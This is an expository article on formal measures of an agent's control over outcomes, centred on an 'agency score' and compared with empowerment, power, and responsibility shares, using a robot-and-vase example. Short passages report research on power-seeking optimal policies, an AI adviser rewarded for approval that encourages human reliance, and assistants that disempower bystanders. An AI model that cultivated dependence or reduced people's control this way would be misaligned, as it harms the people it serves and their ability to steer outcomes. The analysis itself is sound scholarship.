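The published version of the 2023 paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues has "or" here, and so does the 2025 thesis. Taken literally, the formula means that a car at one end of the street collides with a pedestrian crossing at the other end, 60 metres away. For a car in the middle of the model, at x = 30 and y = 8, the pedestrian has 976 possible positions. The formula with "or" counts 726 of them (74 per cent) as collisions, while "and" would make it 121 (12 per cent).

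The literal formula would also make collisions very hard to avoid. A pedestrian who crosses the whole street must come within 5 metres of the car's y, wherever the car is along the street. A car that drives past a pedestrian on the pavement must come within 5 metres of her x. H and L would then both be close to 1 in most situations, and the score would be close to 0. This is hard to reconcile with the average scores of about 0.5 that the study reports with enough scenarios. The "or" may therefore be a misprint for "and". Only the code, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues link to from the paper, would show what they computed, so anyone who wants to reuse the definition should check it first.

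Even with "and", the definition would count a car as having hit the pedestrian if it stopped with its recorded position four metres from hers. Such a safety margin may be sensible, but the score then measures control over near misses as well as collisions.

### Other people and machines

The vase could instead stand on a heavy cabinet that tips over only if two robots push it at the same moment. The first robot can push or not. Its score is 0 if the investigator assumes that the second robot never pushes, 0.5 if the second pushes with probability 0.5, and 1 if it always pushes. The first robot is the same in each case, so only evidence about the second, such as a log of its movements, can show which score applies.

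Suppose instead that either robot can tip the cabinet by itself and that both always push. Each robot has a score of 0, because the other would break the vase anyway, but the pair has a score of 1, because together they could have left the cabinet standing. Each manufacturer could therefore show that its own robot had no control over the accident. Cano Córdoba leaves aside this kind of difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In such cases an investigator can compute a joint score by treating the robots as one agent that chooses for both, but that score doesn't determine how to divide the blame.

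Assumptions about people matter in the same way. In the collision model, a "hesitancy factor" sets how readily the pedestrian steps in front of the car. Despite the name, 0 is the most cautious setting. At 0 she never goes where the car could hit her, so H is 0 and the agency score for a collision is 0 however the car drives. At 1 she ignores the car completely.

Treating people as part of chance can also fail if they learn the robot's habits. Suppose people move the vase somewhere safer once they know the robot usually drives fast, and this cuts the risk from a fast trip from 0.8 to 0.3. A robot that always drives fast then has a reach probability of 0.3, while one that rarely does so still faces a risk of 0.8 on each fast trip. No single transition probability for "drive fast" fits both. The investigator can repair the model by adding the robot's recent driving record to the state, though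 this makes the model larger.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

In a real case, the risks of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 would be estimates. An *interval MDP* gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. Suppose tests put the risk at 0.7 to 0.9 for the fast drive, 0.1 to 0.3 for the slow drive, and 0.05 to 0.15 for the long corridor. H at the depot is then between 0.7 and 0.9, and L is between 0.05 and 0.15. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 and at most 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the robot has considerable control wherever the true values lie in these ranges.

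For a larger model, this takes four calculations instead of two, to find the largest and smallest possible values of H and of L. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general model, the robust MDP, which allows any set of possible transition probabilities. Finding the policy with the best worst-case reward is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, but it becomes efficient under a common assumption called rectangularity, which requires the uncertainty in one state to be independent of the uncertainty in the others.

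In practice, the risks are often not independent. Suppose the investigator doesn't know how fragile the vase is, and that fragility multiplies all three risks by the same unknown factor f, between 0.5 and 1.25. The score is then 0.8f − 0.1f = 0.7f, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.875. Treating the risks as independent gives a range from 0.275 to 0.95, which contains the true score but is wider than necessary. Its lower end combines the lowest H, 0.4, with the highest L, 0.125, although the first requires a tough vase and the second a fragile one.

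Reporting only the worst case would also be a mistake. Abate and colleagues give an example in which one action moves the agent to a rewarding state with probability ξ and another does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action reaches that state, but for every other value the second action is better. The agency score for reaching the state in one step is 2ξ − ξ = ξ. An investigator who reported only the lowest score would conclude that the agent had no control, when the score could be as high as 0.5.

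Intervals can't make up for facts the model leaves out. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days the vase stands at the edge of its shelf, where a fast drive is certain to break it, and on other days it stands further back, where a fast drive never does. The risks of the slow drive and the long corridor are the same in both positions. A model that ignores the position gives the fast drive a risk of 0.8 and the depot a score of 0.7, as before. But a robot that can see the vase from the depot can choose its route according to the vase's position. To break the vase, it drives fast when the vase is at the edge and slowly when it isn't, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. To protect the vase, it takes the long corridor when the vase is at the edge and drives fast when it isn't, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. The depot's score is then 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76.

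Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the method needs a correct model containing everything relevant, and that in many cases nobody has one, but has some hope that realistic simulators and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular physical systems, will help. The investigator's model may also differ from the one in which the agent learned its policy, for example because the investigator has divided a continuous street into a grid.

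### A checklist for reporting a score

An agency score is much easier to check if the investigator reports the following with it:

1. The states and actions in the model, and which facts about the state the agent could perceive.
2. The comparison set, with a reason for each exclusion and a second score that includes the disputed policies.
3. The deadline, if there is one, and where it comes from.
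4. The exact definition of the outcome, tried out by hand on a few situations that clearly should and shouldn't count.
5. The assumed behaviour of other people and machines, and a joint score if several agents contributed.
6. The range of scores that the uncertain probabilities allow.

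## Other measures of control

The agency score requires a named outcome and a model of the environment, and it does not depend on what the agent actually did. Psychologists, roboticists and game theorists use other measures of control that differ from it on one or more of these points. Some rank the same agents differently, so the choice of measure matters.

### With and without the action

Psychologists who study how people and animals learn from the effects of their actions use a measure called *contingency*. It is the probability of an outcome when the agent performs an action, minus the probability when it doesn't:

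ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In the short corridor, the contingency between driving fast and a broken vase is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the agency score. At the depot, "no action" is ambiguous, because a robot that doesn't drive fast down the short corridor may drive slowly there or take the long corridor. If it does each half the time, its risk of breaking the vase is 0.15 and the contingency is 0.65. The agency score removes the ambiguity by comparing the policies with the highest and lowest risk, so it is the largest contingency between any two policies.

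Contingency is the better choice when an investigator has records but no model, because it requires only a count of broken vases on fast trips and on other trips. But the records would understate the danger of speed if the robot drove fast mainly when the vase stood well back on its shelf. Liljeholm (2021) points out in *Agency and goal-directed choice* that the formula does not account for such confounding factors.

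Liljeholm mainly objects that psychologists usually calculate contingency for a reward, and what counts as a reward keeps changing. Suppose one room has a lever that gives food and another that gives water, while both levers in a second room give the same random mixture of the two. To someone equally hungry and thirsty, all four levers are worth the same. After a large meal, that person wants water, and only the first room lets them choose it.

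Liljeholm therefore favours *instrumental divergence*, which measures how much the possible results of two actions differ, whatever anybody wants. If T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities of result o under the two actions, and T*(o) is their average, then

ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂[T₁(o) / T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂[T₂(o) / T*(o)]

With logarithms to base 2, the value is 0 if the actions have identical results and 1 if they never have a result in common. For the two speeds in the short corridor, with "broken" and "intact" as the only results, the value is 0.28. If the time of arrival also counts as part of the result, the value rises to 1 even though the robot's control over the vase is the same, because a fast trip always takes 5 minutes and a slow one always takes 9.

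Some evidence suggests that people value this kind of control. Norton and Liljeholm scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers chose between gambling rooms that differed in payoff and in divergence. A model that treated divergence as a reward in itself predicted their choices better than models based on money alone. This supports instrumental divergence as an account of what people look for in an environment, but someone investigating a broken vase still needs a measure of the agent's control over that vase.

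### Empowerment in two corridors

*Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to its later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of control that works for any agent and any task. The formula is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) P(s′ | a) log₂[P(s′ | a) / P(s′)]

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions and later states s′.

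We can treat an action as a message that an observer tries to identify from the later state alone. The *mutual information* I(A; S′) is the average amount by which seeing that state reduces the observer's uncertainty about the action. Its maximum over all probability distributions over actions is the *channel capacity*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that channel capacity measures potential influence, and that the distribution giving the maximum need not resemble anything the agent does.

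Suppose the observer sees only whether the vase is broken or intact. In the short corridor, with risks of 0.8 and 0.2, the robot's empowerment is about 0.28 bits. In another corridor, where a fast drive breaks the vase with probability 0.6 and a slow drive never does, its empowerment is about 0.41 bits, although the agency score is 0.6 in both corridors.

To see why, suppose the robot chooses its speed by coin toss, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In the first corridor, a broken vase makes it 80 per cent likely that the robot drove fast, and an intact one makes it 80 per cent likely that it drove slowly. Either way 0.72 bits remain, so the observer gains 0.28. In the second corridor, a broken vase leaves no uncertainty, because the robot must have driven fast. An intact vase leaves 0.86 bits, because the robot may have driven fast and been lucky. The vase survives 70 per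 cent of the time, so on average 0.60 bits remain and the observer gains 0.40. If the robot drives fast on 41 per cent of trips instead of half, the gain rises to its maximum of 0.41.

The coin-toss figures, 0.28 and 0.40, are also the instrumental divergences of the two corridors. For two actions, instrumental divergence equals the mutual information when the agent takes each action equally often, so it cannot exceed empowerment.

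Empowerment is thus higher when some result identifies the action with certainty, so it can rank two cases in the opposite order from the agency score. A robot with risks of 0.5 and 0 has a lower agency score than in the short corridor but a higher empowerment, 0.32 bits compared with 0.28. Empowerment also shrinks much faster than the gap between the risks when both are near one half. Risks of 0.55 and 0.45 give an agency score of 0.1 but an empowerment of only 0.007 bits.

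The agency score is the more useful of the two for questions about harm. Over 100 trips, driving slowly instead of fast saves an average of 60 vases in either corridor, even though a broken vase is better evidence of speeding in the second.

Empowerment is more useful when nobody has a particular outcome in mind, such as when a designer wants to know whether a robot is about to get stuck. But the designer still has to decide which parts of the later state to include. At the depot, the robot's empowerment over "broken or intact" is 0.40 bits. Including the corridor the robot took raises it to 1.15 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper, handles this choice with a "sensor", which selects the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control.

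### Motion and outside causes

A system can move and change its surroundings without controlling anything. Tsiokos proposes two checks against mistaking such activity for control in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026). The first is to calculate empowerment for a system with only one action. Its state may keep changing, but its empowerment must be 0, and Tsiokos confirms this for one, two and three steps. The long corridor is such a system.

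Tsiokos's other check, on outside causes, uses a toy system in which a schedule that the agent can't influence sets the next state. Empowerment is 0 if the schedule is correctly modeled as part of the environment, but 1 bit if its settings are wrongly modeled as the agent's actions.

The same mistake would inflate an agency score. An investigator who mistook the customer's coin toss for the robot's choice of corridor would get a score of 0.7 instead of 0.3. Neither formula reveals the error, so the investigator has to check that the supposed action would have changed if the robot had been running a different program.

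Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, warn of a related problem when researchers divide empowerment by the energy it uses. If waiting uses no energy, changes that the environment makes on its own can look like control that required no energy. They recommend counting all the energy used, or stating a "do nothing" policy and counting only the energy used beyond what that policy would use. They prefer to report, as their main measure, the highest empowerment achievable within a given limit on average energy use.

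In the courier example, trip time can serve as the cost. With a limit of 7 minutes on the average trip, empowerment over the vase at the depot stays at 0.40 bits. Only the mixture of fast drives and long-corridor trips has to meet the limit, and the mixture that achieves 0.40 bits averages 6.6 minutes. The same limit reduces the agency score from 0.7 to 0.47, because each policy used to calculate the score has to meet the limit by itself, which rules out always taking the long corridor.

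### Possible, believed and usable control

A robot may have control that it doesn't know about, or believe it has control that it lacks. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) count beliefs and desires as part of agency and separate three quantities. *Objective empowerment* measures the control the environment allows, using the environment's true probabilities. *Subjective empowerment* measures the control the agent believes it has, using its beliefs about those probabilities. *True empowerment* would be the control the agent can actually exercise, but Wilson and colleagues have no working definition of it.

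The agency score calculated so far is objective. If the courier robot's software wrongly assumes a risk of 0.2 at either speed, the score in the short corridor is still 0.6, but the same calculation with the robot's beliefs gives 0. An investigator can report both numbers. The difference matters for blame because a robot can't use control that its model leaves out.

Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their measure on a small maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Going left or right traps it on that side. Its subjective empowerment is 1 bit at the start, because left and right look equally likely to lead to cheese and so count as a single option. Visiting the cue raises this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because all three actions then have different expected results. Once the agent is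 trapped, its subjective empowerment is 0.

The maze resembles the case of the vase behind one of two doors. Limiting the comparison set to what the robot could perceive, as in that case, helps measure usable control but does not account for false beliefs.

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, which allows any mixture of actions, from actual empowerment, which allows only those that fit the agent's preferences. An agent that wants cheese always visits the cue first, so its actual empowerment is 0. This makes actual empowerment a poor guide to accountability. A vandal's robot that always drives fast would have no actual empowerment over the vase, and it would appear to have less control the more determined the vandal was.

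### Power over many goals

Some researchers measure how well an agent could do at a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, and the factor in front rescales the result. The average depends on how likely each goal is.

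A version without discounting shows how this relates to the agency score. Take two equally likely goals, a broken vase and an intact one. From the depot, the robot can break the vase with probability 0.8 and keep it intact with probability 0.9, so its average is 0.85. In the long corridor, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5. For an outcome and its opposite with equal weights, the average is always one half plus half the agency score.

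This relation fails when the weights are unequal. If the intact vase has a weight of 0.9, the long corridor scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the short corridor only 0.8. The robot has more "power" in the corridor where it can't affect anything, because the likelier goal usually happens by itself. Oberman (2026) rejects Turner's measure on these grounds in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, arguing that a measure of power should reflect steering rather than luck and shouldn't depend on assumed probabilities of goals.

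Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, examine a measure by Heitzig and Potham that needs no such probabilities:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over a list of goals, and C(s, g) is the probability that a person in state s would achieve goal g if they pursued it. This probability comes from a model of how the person would act, which need not be optimal. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, one certain goal and one impossible goal add up to 1, while two goals with a 50% chance each add up to 0.5.

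Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example with four goals and three steps to show how far such a measure can differ from empowerment. One assistant blocks every move towards a goal but lets the person flip any of seven switches that don't affect the goals. The person has eight options at each step, flipping one switch or none, so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal at any step. This allows 12 successful courses of events and one where nothing happens, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant designed to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore act like the first one, leaving the person unable to reach any goal.

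They built that example to make the point, but they also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was one of the goals. Even then, the rankings by empowerment and by individual power agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 means full agreement). Measures of goal attainment are therefore better for assessing what a person can still achieve, provided that somebody can draw up a sensible list of goals, but for a single harm such a list adds nothing to the agency score.

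### Control lost to someone else

An agent can also lose control because of what another agent does. If a cleaning robot parks across the entrance to the short corridor, the courier robot's score at the depot falls from 0.7 to 0, because only the long corridor is left.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this kind of loss with empowerment. They study an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, while a bystander moves about in the same space. The bystander's loss is

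D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with less weight on later steps. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

The experiments used 400 small, generated grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost empowerment in 96 per cent of worlds when this assistant tried to infer the user's goal, and in 27 per cent when it maximised the user's empowerment. The layouts and abilities were the same, so the difference came from the objective.

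The percentages depend on the reference, an assistant that acts at random, which may itself obstruct the bystander. Yang and colleagues also define J using the mutual information under the bystander's own policy instead of the maximum over all policies. By this definition, a bystander who always takes the same action has no empowerment to lose, however many options the assistant removes. The drop in the agency score avoids this problem but requires naming an outcome that the bystander might care about.

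Oberman considers a subtler case, in which a person loses control to an AI system that can only give advice. The person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had planned. Oberman measures the person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of the min over the adviser's messages of V(x, ε)

where V is the expected value, by the person's own standards, from state x.

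Suppose a human operator chooses how the courier robot travels and wants the vase to survive. Alone, she can choose the long corridor, and the vase survives with probability 0.9. If she follows advice half the time and the adviser always recommends the fast drive, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In this example, the guaranteed value falls by ε times the agency score.

In Oberman's model, ε grows as the adviser encourages reliance and shrinks when it stops. The incentive to encourage reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for approval includes encouraging reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15.

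Oberman's "disempowerment index" measures the loss that has occurred, which is the value the person could have obtained alone at the start minus the expected value of the current situation. If the adviser always recommends the long corridor, the operator still gets 0.9 and the index is 0, although she can guarantee only 0.55. The guaranteed value is therefore the better measure of how exposed she is, while the index better measures how much harm the advice has done.

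### Dividing a change into shares

The agency score doesn't divide control between decisions or between agents, but Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) provide a way to do so in *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*. They start with a *parametric Markov chain*, a model whose transition probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, and assume that a separate agent controls each number. When the numbers change from one setting to another, each number receives a share of the resulting change in the outcome's probability. The shares must add up to the whole change, and a number that has no effect must receive nothing.

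One method that meets these conditions is the *Aumann–Shapley value*, from the theory of cost sharing. If f is the probability of the outcome and the settings change from x to x′, then

share of i = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + t(x′ − x)) dt

This amounts to moving all the numbers to their new values at the same pace and adding up each one's effect along the way.

For the courier robot, let c be the probability that it takes the short corridor and v the probability that it drives fast there. The risk to the vase is f = 0.1 + 0.1c + 0.6cv. Raising c and v together from 0 to 1 increases the risk from 0.1 to 0.8. The corridor's share of the increase is ∫(0.1 + 0.6t) dt = 0.4, and the speed's share is ∫0.6t dt = 0.3, where t is the shared value of c and v as they rise from 0 to 1.

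Changing one decision at a time earlier gave two answers, either 0.1 for the corridor and 0.6 for the speed, or 0.7 for the corridor and 0 for the speed. The Aumann–Shapley shares are the averages for each decision, 0.4 for the corridor and 0.3 for the speed. Other routes between the settings give other shares, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) advises checking case by case which of them are meaningful.

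The method also covers the case of the two robots that each push over the cabinet when one push would have been enough. Each robot's agency score is 0, but changing both from "never push" to "always push" raises the probability of a broken vase from 0 to 1, and the method assigns each robot half of this increase, or 0.5.

Shares depend on the starting point. If the fast robot is compared with one that drives slowly down the short corridor, the whole increase of 0.6 is attributed to speed. Baier and colleagues also stress that their notion of responsibility has no moral meaning and ignores what anyone knew. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) defines similar shares for comparing players within one game, and cautions against comparing the shares across models. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)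 also assigns responsibility to individual players, in a setting that involves chance.

Shares are suited to dividing a result among several decisions or agents that have changed, while the agency score is better for finding out what one agent could have done.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Does it name a target outcome? | Does it use the agent's actual policy? | Does it need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
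| Agency score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contingency | Yes | Only if "no action" means the agent's usual behaviour | No, records can be enough |
| Instrumental divergence | No | No | No, records can be enough |
| Empowerment | No, but someone chooses which parts of the state count | No | Yes |
| Bystander's loss of empowerment | No | Yes | Yes, or a simulator |
| Turner's power | No, it averages over many goals | No | Yes |
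| Individual power | No, it uses a list of goals | It uses a model of the person's behaviour | Yes |
| Guaranteed value under advice | It uses the person's own values | No | Yes |
| Responsibility shares | Yes | Yes, if the new settings describe it | Yes |

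## Why control does not show intention

At the depot, the courier's robot and the vandal's robot have the same agency score for a broken vase, 0.7. The score depends on the MDP, the outcome and the comparison set, but not on what the agents want. Two agents that share the same MDP, outcome and comparison set have the same H and L, so their scores, H − L, are equal whatever numbers the example uses.

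The score isn't calculated from the agent's behaviour. A robot that always takes the long corridor still scores 0.7 at the depot, although it does everything it can to protect the vase. An agent's own policy can affect the score only if the investigator had left that policy out of the comparison set and then adds it.

Another reason control does not show intention is that an outcome and its opposite have the same score. If a score of 0.7 were evidence that the robot was trying to break the vase, it would be equally good evidence that the robot was trying to protect it.

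The same is true of Mr Jones and his sprinkler in MacDermott and colleagues' example. If he watered every morning out of habit, whether or not the grass needed it, he would no longer be watering to make it green, but his agency score for green grass would stay the same.

Control and intention may still tend to occur together in practice, because an agent that wants an outcome often looks for ways to bring it about. A vandal might fit his robot with a hammer, which would raise H. But a courier who bought the same robot second-hand, with the hammer already fitted, would have the same H, so the evidence of the vandal's intention would be that he fitted the hammer, not his score.

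### Drivers, lottery tickets and a locked room

A driver passing a pedestrian on the pavement might have a 0.95 probability of hitting her by turning the wheel towards her and a 0.001 probability by driving on. The driver's score for the collision is then 0.949, well above the robot's score for the vase. Most drivers are in this position many times a day without intending to hit anyone.

Someone who buys one of the ten million tickets in a lottery raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.0000001, so her score is 0.0000001. Many people would say that she hopes to win rather than intends to, but winning is her only reason for buying the ticket.

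An agent can have an intention even when its score is exactly 0. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) describes Sue, who believes that her rain dance could end a drought. She hates the local farmers, so she deliberately doesn't dance. It wouldn't have rained whatever she did, but she clearly intended the drought to continue. Her score would be high if we calculated it from her beliefs instead of the facts. However, false beliefs can't explain every case of intention with a low score, since the lottery buyer may know her odds.

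In a seventeenth-century example from John Locke, somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has longed to meet, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. His score for staying is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of a prisoner who hates the company and would leave if he could. If somebody unlocked the door without the first man noticing, his score would rise to 1, but his reason for staying would not change.

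### What a broken vase is evidence for

Control does affect how much an investigator can learn from an outcome. A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the earlier odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an investigator wonders whether the robot wants the vase broken or intact, and assumes it follows the best policy for whichever it wants. The vase breaks with probability 0.8 if the robot wants it broken and 0.1 if the robot wants it intact, so a broken vase has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of "wants breakage". If the investigator initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of "wants breakage" rises to 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If the initial odds of "wants breakage" were 1 to 1,000, its probability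 would still be below 1 per cent.

In a building where the risk ranges from 0.75 to 0.8, the ratio would be only 1.07. The vase would probably break whatever the robot wanted, so the investigator could learn almost nothing about the robot's intention from a broken vase.

The agency score determines how often the investigator would guess correctly from the vase alone. Assume the two hypotheses are equally likely and the investigator guesses "wants breakage" when the vase is broken and "avoids breakage" when it is intact. The guess is then right with probability one half plus half the score, by the same arithmetic as for Turner's measure of power. This probability is 0.85 at the depot but only 0.525 in the riskier building.

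This fits the view of Cano Córdoba and colleagues that any verdict on intention is very weak when the score is very low. Their method gives no verdict when the score is below a chosen threshold. But that rule can discard strong evidence when a rare outcome has happened. For example, the robot's score for causing a fire was 0.0099, but a fire would be a hundred times more likely if the robot wanted one than if it was trying to avoid one.

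| Hypotheses compared | Probability of the outcome under each | Likelihood ratio | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants breakage or avoids it, at the depot | 0.8 and 0.1 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Wants breakage or avoids it, in the riskier building | 0.8 and 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| Wants a fire or avoids it | 0.01 and 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Wants breakage or is merely in a hurry, at the depot | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |

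The last row covers the vandal and the courier. Both send the robot fast down the short corridor, so a broken vase is equally likely with either owner and doesn't change the odds between them. Three broken vases in three trips favour "wants breakage" over "avoids breakage" by a factor of 8³ = 512, but the likelihood ratio between the vandal and the courier stays at 1 however many trips the robot makes.

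In a hypothetical group of 1,000 robots, one belongs to a vandal, 899 to hurried couriers and 100 to careful couriers who use the long corridor. If each robot makes one trip, we should expect about 730 broken vases, of which the careful couriers' robots break 10 and the vandal's robot 0.8. Learning that a particular robot broke its vase therefore lowers the probability that it belongs to a careful courier from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent, but raises the probability that it belongs to the vandal only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. High control makes a broken vase good evidence that the robot's owner wasn't trying to protect it, but most owners who weren't trying to protect it were in a hurry and did not intend to break it.

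If the investigator knows from a log that the robot drove fast, the broken vase gives no further evidence about what the robot intended. Driving fast breaks the vase with probability 0.8 whatever the robot's purpose.

### Frankfurt and the idle override

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people can be responsible for something they couldn't have avoided. In one example, Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear, Frankfurt does not hold him responsible. If Jones acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, Frankfurt holds him responsible, even though Jones would have given in to the threat anyway. Jones faces the same threat and does the same thing in both versions,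 but for different reasons.

A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat. Frankfurt therefore adds a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide. Black will step in, by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against what Black wants. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones had no alternative.

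Suppose Black has secretly fitted the vandal's robot with an override that forces it to drive fast down the short corridor if the robot is about to do anything else. H and L are now both 0.8, so the score is 0. The vandal tells the robot to drive fast, it does, and the override never operates. The vandal intends the breakage just as much as before.

Frankfurt's argument therefore supports separating control from intention. It challenges the inference from a lack of control to a lack of responsibility. Cano Córdoba claims only that there is too little evidence of intention when the agent's actions have little effect on the outcome. An investigator who took a low score to mean that no one was responsible would be going beyond this claim, and a manufacturer could then escape blame by pointing to an idle backup that would have caused the same harm.

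Redefining the outcome can raise the score again. Frankfurt grants that it is "in a way up to" Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. If the outcome is "vase broken without the override", H is still 0.8, but L is 0 because choosing the long corridor would trigger the override. The resulting score of 0.8 measures control over how the vase comes to be broken, but the robot still has no control over whether the vase breaks.

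### A car that can only turn right

Fischer, who developed his account of control with Mark Ravizza, describes a driver who steers his car to the right in the normal way. Unknown to him, the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right in exactly the same way whatever he did. In Fischer's words, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car." The driver has *guidance control* because he actually steers the car, but he lacks *regulative control*, the power to steer it somewhere else.

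The agency score is a graded measure of something close to regulative control, and it is 0 for "the car goes right". Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. Part of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from changes in how writers use the word "control". In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer accepts that responsibility need not require control, meaning the kind that determinism is usually thought to erode. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), he holds that responsibility does require control, but by then he uses the word to include guidance control.

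An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. To test this, we hold fixed the way the agent actually reached the decision and ask whether a sufficient reason to act differently could have led the agent to do so. The agent must also recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern. For guidance control of a consequence, such as a broken vase, the result must also depend on what the agent does when we set aside any backup that was never triggered. An investigator could check this dependence for the robot with the override by deleting the override from the MDP and recalculating the score, which is again 0.7.

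It isn't always obvious what to delete. In one of Fischer's cases, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Sharks he doesn't know about would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In a case Fischer takes from Randolph Clarke, Sam forgets that he promised to babysit. A scientist was monitoring Sam's thoughts and would have stopped him from remembering, but never needed to. Clarke thinks Sam is responsible for not turning up.

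John's score for saving the child and Sam's score for turning up are both 0. Fischer's account can treat the two cases differently because it keeps the actual conditions, such as the sharks in the water, but ignores a scientist's intervention that never took place. However, he admits that his notion of an idle trigger is "fuzzy around the edges", and an MDP has no label that separates these two kinds of obstacle, so an investigator would have to make that judgement and defend it.

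So Fischer disagrees in substance, not just in wording, with anyone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives. But guidance control is no better evidence of intention than the agency score is. The courier would have chosen the long corridor if the customer had offered her a large enough bonus for an intact vase, and the vase would then probably have survived. The same may well be true of the vandal. Both can therefore have guidance control of the breakage, although only the vandal wants it.

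### Control with a plan built in

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, defines control in terms of the agent's plans. An agent's control with respect to a goal is its success rate across a well-chosen set of circumstances. In each of these circumstances, a plan containing that goal helps to cause the agent's behaviour. A darts player who aims for the bullseye a hundred times and hits it eleven times has control of degree 0.11. Events that the agent does not represent as furthering the plan are not under its control.

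By this definition, the vandal's control over breaking the vase is 0.8, while the courier has none, because the breakage is only a side effect of her plan. Control then shows that the outcome was part of the agent's plan, but only because the definition requires it to be. An investigator can't use this kind of control to discover the plan, since measuring it requires knowing the plan first.

On Shepherd's account, acting intentionally means exercising enough control to bring one's behaviour close to a good plan. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) describes a common reason for requiring control, which is that it rules out accidents. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket acts in order to win, but if her number comes up, she hasn't won intentionally.

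Even control and intention together don't guarantee an intentional action. Shepherd recalls Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass. The intention upsets him so much that his hand trembles and knocks the glass over. He could have knocked it over or left it alone, and he meant to knock it over, but he didn't do it by carrying out his plan. Because of problems like this, Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defines action by guidance instead of by its mental causes.

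Shepherd's measure also differs from the agency score in a way that has nothing to do with plans. The score can be written as

H + (1 − L) − 1

which is the best success rate at bringing the outcome about, plus the best success rate at preventing it, minus 1. At the depot this is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. Shepherd's control requires success only at the agent's actual goal.

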